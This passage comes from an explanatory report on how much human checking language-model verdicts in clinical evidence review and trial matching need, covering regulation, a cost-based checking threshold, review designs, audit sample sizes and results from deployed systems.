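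| AI Act literacy duty, in effect now | Applies in the EU | Applies in the EU | Nothing specific; the employer must support training |
| Cochrane and partners, 2025 | Applies to their reviews | Doesn't apply | Oversee the AI and report its judgements |
| NICE, 2024 | Applies if someone submits the evidence to NICE | Doesn't apply | Be capable and informed |
| WHO, 2024 | Little direct bearing | Advice only | Watch for automation bias |

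These categories depend heavily on the maker's stated purpose. In the EU, instructions, technical documents and sales material all count as evidence of that purpose, so a company that sells a tool to review teams but advertises answers about individual patients risks having it classed as a device. The rules are harder to apply when a doctor pastes a trial report into a general chatbot and asks about a patient. If the chatbot's maker never intended that use, the device rules may not apply to the chatbot, but a hospital in the EU would still have its literacy duty.

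Regulation is also lighter where a mistake could spread further. A wrong verdict on metformin affects one woman, while one in a systematic review can influence a guideline that thousands of doctors follow. The FDA accepts practice guidelines and peer-reviewed studies as information for unregulated software. If a review team's loosely defined oversight misses an error, clinicians could therefore later check a new verdict against a trusted source that contains it.

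## When does a person still need to check, and how much?

The law requires a competent person to oversee some of these systems, but the hospital or review team decides how much to check. It has to weigh the effort of checking a verdict against the harm an unnoticed error would do.

### When a check is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that a verdict is wrong, s the chance that a reviewer catches the error, H the cost of a missed error and c the cost of a review. Checking one verdict prevents an average loss of p × s × H, so it is worth doing when that exceeds c, which means when

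p > c / (s × H)

Suppose a check takes six minutes of an expert's time and costs $5, the reviewer catches 80% of errors, and a missed error costs $1,000. Checking is then worth the cost when the chance of an error is above $5 / (0.8 × $1,000), or about 0.6%. Even the best models in the earlier comparisons got about one verdict in ten wrong, so at these costs the team should check every verdict.

How much a person needs to check depends mostly on H, the cost of a missed error. If a missed error only makes someone read an irrelevant abstract and costs $20, the threshold is 31%, and most verdicts aren't worth checking. If it puts a patient in intensive care and costs $50,000, the threshold is one in 8,000.

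The catch rate is harder to estimate. *Performance of Zero-Shot Classifiers for Categorizing RCT Abstracts by Intervention Type* (Buitrago-Garcia, Courvoisier and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 trial by Gartlehner and colleagues in which people working alone missed 13% of the relevant studies when screening abstracts, which suggests a catch rate of about 0.87. The dermatology physicians described earlier did much worse with cited passages, as most of them judged 11 of the system's 24 wrong answers to be supported. A catch rate near 0.5 would raise the threshold in the example to 1%, because each check would catch fewer errors.

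The rule also leaves out correct verdicts that the reviewer wrongly overturns. If the reviewer overturns 1% of correct verdicts and each of these mistakes also costs $1,000, the threshold rises from 0.6% to about 1.9%.

### How common true statements are

Some of a model's verdicts are more likely to be wrong than others. Suppose a model accepts 90% of the statements that the evidence entails (its sensitivity) and rejects 90% of the rest (its specificity). If a team gives it 1,000 statements, of which 100 are entailed, it accepts 90 of those 100 and 90 of the other 900, so half of its 180 "entailment" verdicts are wrong.

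The table repeats the calculation for other shares of true statements.

| Statements truly entailed | Wrong "entailment" verdicts | Wrong verdicts among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 of 180 (50%) | 10 of 820 (1.2%) |
| 50% | 50 of 500 (10%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |
| 95% | 5 of 860 (0.6%) | 95 of 140 (68%) |

The first row resembles trial matching, where few patients qualify for any one trial, and the second resembles NLI4CT. The last row resembles checking a careful draft in which nearly every statement is true. In that case, the "entailment" verdicts fall just under the 0.6% threshold, so a team could check only a sample of them and spend its time on the objections, two-thirds of which would be false alarms.

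A single accuracy figure doesn't show any of this. *Artificial intelligence in clinical trial participant recruitment and retention* pools studies of tools that identify eligibility criteria in patients' records, and reports an accuracy of 0.93 and a sensitivity of 0.80. Those figures would fit a collection in which about a fifth of the items were positive. Despite the high accuracy, the tools missed one positive item in five.

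### Five ways to organise the checking

| Design | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| An expert on every verdict | Errors of any kind, including confident ones | Errors that the expert shares, or overlooks through trust or fatigue |
| A model as second reader | Human slips that the model judges differently | Errors that the person and the model both make |
| Review of flagged verdicts only | Errors that come with a warning | Confident, consistent errors |
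| Random audit | The overall error rate and changes in it | Nearly all individual errors, and rare kinds of error |
| Silent running before use | Failures on local cases, before anyone relies on a verdict | Effects on people's decisions and workload, and anything that changes later |

Teams can combine these. A hospital might run a model silently for two months, then review its flagged verdicts and audit the rest.

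### Reviewing only what the software flags

In the CIViC audit described earlier, the software flagged an entry if any of three runs disagreed with the curator's verdict. To find out what the flags missed, Reisle and colleagues also reviewed 90 entries chosen at random:

| | Entries | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14 | 4 | 28.6% |
| Not flagged | 76 | 3 | 3.9% |
| All | 90 | 7 | 7.8% |

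A set of 1,000 such entries would contain about 78 errors. The software would flag about 156 entries, which would contain about 45 of the errors. Editors who read only those entries would save 84% of the work but miss about 33 errors.

These estimates are based on only seven errors in 90 entries. Flags caught four of the seven, which is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from 18% to 90%. The number of unseen errors, estimated at 33, could be anywhere from 7 to 94. A later review of every flagged entry in the database found that 37% of the checkable flags pointed to real problems. This makes the first row of the table more certain, but not the second.

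If a check costs $5 and the reviewer catches 80% of errors, then by the decision rule, reading a flagged entry is worthwhile when a missed error costs more than about $22, and reading an unflagged one when it costs more than about $160. Reviewing only the flagged entries therefore makes sense only between those two figures, and a wrong entry in a database that guides cancer treatment could easily cost more than $160. Reisle and colleagues present the flags as a way to set priorities while the existing expert oversight continues.

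CIViC's curators had already given a verdict on every entry, so the software could compare its answer with theirs. Many hospitals won't have human verdicts to compare against, so the flags will have to come from the model's own confidence signals, which miss many errors.

In *AI-assisted workflow enables rapid, high-fidelity breast cancer clinical trial eligibility prescreening*, Rosenthal, Hahesy and colleagues (2025) tested MSK-MATCH, a system of that second kind, on past records of 731 patients and six trials. The system settled 61.9% of cases by itself and sent the rest to people. The combined workflow was 98.6% accurate. If all the errors were among the automatic verdicts, about 2.3% of those verdicts were wrong, which is a good result but still well above 0.6%.

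For the cases sent to people, AI-written explanations cut the screening time from 20 minutes to 43 seconds. The records averaged about 121 documents per patient, so in that time a reviewer can read the explanation and perhaps the passages it cites, but not the whole record. That is risky because a model's explanation is often coherent even when its decision is wrong. *Real-world validation of a multimodal LLM-powered pipeline* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which clinicians rated a model's explanations as coherent for 97% of its correct eligibility decisions and 75% of its incorrect ones.

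A system can also flag a case for a person to check by labelling it ambiguous. *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* describes software that sorts patients into eligible, not eligible and ambiguous. It emails the trial's investigator about each ambiguous case and leaves the case for manual review if the reply doesn't settle it. The software made no errors, while the human reviewers sometimes settled ambiguous cases too early. But language models had written the cases, so the ambiguity was probably easier to spot than in real notes.

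### A model as second reader

Systematic reviews usually have two people classify each abstract independently, and a third person settles disagreements. Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues tested whether software could replace one of these people in sorting 1,054 abstracts of rheumatology trials into drug and non-drug treatments.

One of the models was a version of DeBERTa trained on general inference data. It treats the abstract as evidence and each label as a statement to check. It labelled 88.1% of the abstracts correctly with its best label wording and 69.6% with its worst. A person with no experience of evidence reviews labelled 85.9% correctly. The comparison may favour that person slightly, because an experienced reviewer made the reference labels by correcting that person's labels.

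DeBERTa and the person would make a poor pair, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Both labelled too many trials as drug trials: 80.6% of the trials DeBERTa gave that label were drug trials, compared with 75.6% for the person. The person and another of the models both had trouble with injections into joints, food supplements and biological treatments. A team that sent only disagreements to a third reader would miss the mistakes that both readers made.

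A language model that checks another model's output can share its faults, and may prefer longer answers or the output of related models. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this warning after reviewing 134 studies in which a language model graded health-related output. The models often agreed moderately or strongly with experts, but reliability varied a lot between tasks. The review recommends hiding which model wrote the answer and repeating the judgement. Using a second model from a different family should also help, though on the cancer decisions tested by Zhang and colleagues, all nine models were wrong on more than a third of the guideline items.

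### Random audits and silent running

A random audit estimates the error rate but corrects very few errors. Suppose a model gives 10,000 verdicts a year and 2% are wrong. Auditing 500 of them would find about ten of the 200 errors. The team would learn that the error rate is near 2% and could compare it with its threshold.

An audit should report each label separately. For *TrialMatchAI* (2025), experts checked 950 randomly chosen pairs, each made up of an invented patient and an eligibility criterion. A fine-tuned Phi-4 was 88.8% accurate on inclusion criteria that were "met" and 94.2% accurate on "unclear" ones. Errors on single criteria add up over a whole trial. If a patient meets all ten of a trial's inclusion criteria, the model would label all ten correctly about 30% of the time, assuming its errors are independent.

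In silent running, the model gives verdicts on live cases but nobody involved in care sees them, so they can't bias clinicians' judgement. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS project that worked this way. The team reviewed the software's output afterwards and used it to choose the software's settings and prepare its safety documents.

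Silent running also tests how well the software works on local data, and *TRIAGE* adds that it can reveal a drift in calibration. But *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that it can't show whether the software changes clinicians' decisions or saves them work. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found no formal guidance for hospitals designing such a trial. Testing an evidence checker this way also takes extra work, because somebody has to judge whether the papers support the statements. Radiologists report on every X-ray anyway, but few hospitals routinely record verdicts on evidence.

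### How many local checks are enough?

A team that checks 300 random verdicts and finds no errors can be 95% confident that the model's error rate is below about 1%, because a model with a 1% error rate would have only about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting all 300 right. In general, after n checks without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. Showing that a model is under the 0.6% threshold would take about 480 checks without an error, and showing that it is under one in 8,000 would take about 24,000. No hospital is therefore likely to prove that a model is good enough to go unchecked where an error could put someone in intensive care.

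One error in the 300 checks raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.6%. A model with a true error rate of 0.5% would get through 300 checks without an error only 22% of the time, so a good model can easily fail a test that allows no errors. Reviewers can also miss errors. If they catch 80% of them, finding none in 300 checks shows only that the rate is below about 1.25%.

The sample has to cover each label and each kind of evidence. If only 30 of the 300 verdicts are "entailment", finding no errors among them puts the upper limit on that label's error rate at about 10%. *Evaluating the potential of ChatGPT for patient identification* tested ChatGPT-4.0 on 124 breast cancer cases, 19 of which suited at least one trial. Sensitivity ranged from 0% for some trials to 100% for others, so a good result on one trial's criteria would not have predicted the result on another's. In *AI-Driven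 Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer*, three newer models disagreed with human reviewers more often when a criterion was long, so a team has reason to oversample long criteria.

### For and against an expert on every verdict

The main argument for full review is that some errors come without any warning, so flags won't reveal them and an audit probably won't include them. An expert who reads the evidence has at least a chance of noticing them. When an error could seriously harm a patient, local testing can't show that the model is safe to use without a person checking its output.

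The obvious argument against human checking is the time it takes. At six minutes each, 1,000 verdicts take 100 hours. Having an expert check a machine's work may not even be faster than having the expert do the work. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* reports a randomised trial at Kyoto University Hospital in which 17 physicians completed the task. Those who edited AI drafts finished discharge summaries 59 seconds sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance, and took longer on referrals.

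A tired or trusting expert also catches fewer errors, so full review on paper can turn into approval without reading.

*Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared experts with TrialGPT 2.0, a system that works from instructions alone. Two clinicians at the US National Cancer Institute each judged 100 patients against nine trials, with the system's help on half of them. The reference was a consensus of the clinicians' labels and those from a separate review.

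| | Agreement with the consensus | Poor fits rated "highly recommended" | Good fits rated "low fit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrialGPT 2.0 alone | 89.0% | 8 | 3 |
| Clinicians alone | 94.2% | 14 | 2 |
| Clinicians with TrialGPT 2.0 | 94.0% | 1 | 4 |

The clinicians' own labels were part of the consensus, which inflates their agreement with it. Even so, unaided clinicians recommended badly unsuitable trials more often than the system did, and clinicians using the system almost never recommended them. The numbers in the last column are too small to compare. Decision time fell from 129.8 to 58.4 seconds per patient, but this excludes time spent reading the patient's notes, so the percentage saving on the whole task was smaller.

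These results support still having an expert check high-stakes verdicts, using both the model's analysis and the source text. They don't justify expert review of thousands of low-stakes verdicts, where the same hours would prevent little harm.

### Results from systems in use

Fang and colleagues also ran TrialGPT 2.0 alongside a working tumour board, a meeting where specialists discuss patients' cases, at the University of Illinois. From February to July 2026, staff and the system separately searched for trials for 27 patients, and the board chose from both lists.

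Of the 54 trials the board recommended, the system alone had found 37, the staff alone 9, and both 8. The number of patients with at least one recommended trial rose from 11 to 21. This is a strong result for using a model as a parallel reader, though the study didn't track whether anyone enrolled.

In the same study, a person still had to choose among the 339 trials the system proposed. Clinicians judged only 12 ineligible but recommended 45. They passed over the other eligible trials for reasons such as a better standard treatment or a patient too frail for an intensive regimen.

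The system also rejected trials that the board wanted. In one case it excluded a patient from a trial of first-line treatments because the record showed earlier chemotherapy. The clinicians saw that this chemotherapy had been given when the lung tumour was mistaken for the spread of another cancer, so the lung tumour had never been properly treated. A team that reviewed only the system's suggestions would have missed this error, so an audit should include rejections.

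A randomised trial at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Massachusetts, gives firmer evidence that assisted screening finds more eligible patients. The trial tested a language-model tool called RECTIFIER on 4,476 patients within an ongoing heart failure study (Physician's Weekly, 2025). Staff found 20.4% of patients eligible with the tool and 12.7% by hand, according to Journal for Clinical Studies' *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination*. Part of the gap may reflect speed, since manual screeners may not have reached some patients. Mass General Brigham's *AI screening for clinical trial speeds up enrollment* discloses that three of the researchers hold equity in a company called AIwithCare.

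Better screening doesn't necessarily improve patients' health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in 16 Kenyan primary care facilities that gave some clinicians help from a language model and followed 9,691 patients. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the help and 2.0% of the others, and the adjusted difference wasn't statistically significant. The tool gave general advice rather than checking statements, but the trial is one of the few to measure patient outcomes.

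*Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* reports that people using its software for evidence reviews improved their recall of relevant studies by 71.4%, in relative terms, and spent 44.2% less time on screening. Gartlehner and colleagues also found time savings when people verified data that Claude had extracted.

More results should follow. SWOG's *TrialMatch* (2026) reports that in August the US cancer research network began studying a tool that helps doctors find trials. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *MSK to Deploy Triomics’ AI Platform to Improve Clinical Trial Matching* describes a two-stage rollout of a commercial system at the New York cancer centre.

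### Which verdicts to review and which to sample

A person should check each verdict against its source when any of these is true:

- The verdict could change an identifiable patient's treatment, or the main conclusion of a review or guideline.
- The statement involves a dose, a contraindication, a causal claim or a clinician's opinion that conflicts with test results.
- The verdict is "entailment" and few of the incoming statements are likely to be true.
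- Software chose the evidence and nobody has confirmed that it is relevant and complete.
- Repeated runs, reworded prompts or different models give different verdicts.
- The team hasn't tested this version of the model, with this prompt, on this kind of evidence.

Sampling is enough when all of these hold:

- Local checks put the upper limit of the error rate below the threshold c / (s × H), separately for each label that will go unchecked.
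- New statements and evidence resemble the ones in those checks.
- A later step would catch an error before it did harm, as when a research nurse confirms a patient's eligibility before enrolment.
- The audit continues, and someone has the authority to bring back full review.

The team needs to set a rule for the last condition in advance. Suppose it accepts 10,000 "entailment" verdicts a year and audits 500 of them against a 0.6% error threshold. The audit just meets the threshold if it finds no errors. If it finds one, the estimate for the year is about 20 errors, but the result is compatible with as many as 95. That is a rate of nearly 1%, which exceeds the threshold. The team should then go back to checking every "entailment" verdict until it has found the cause and passed a new round of checks.
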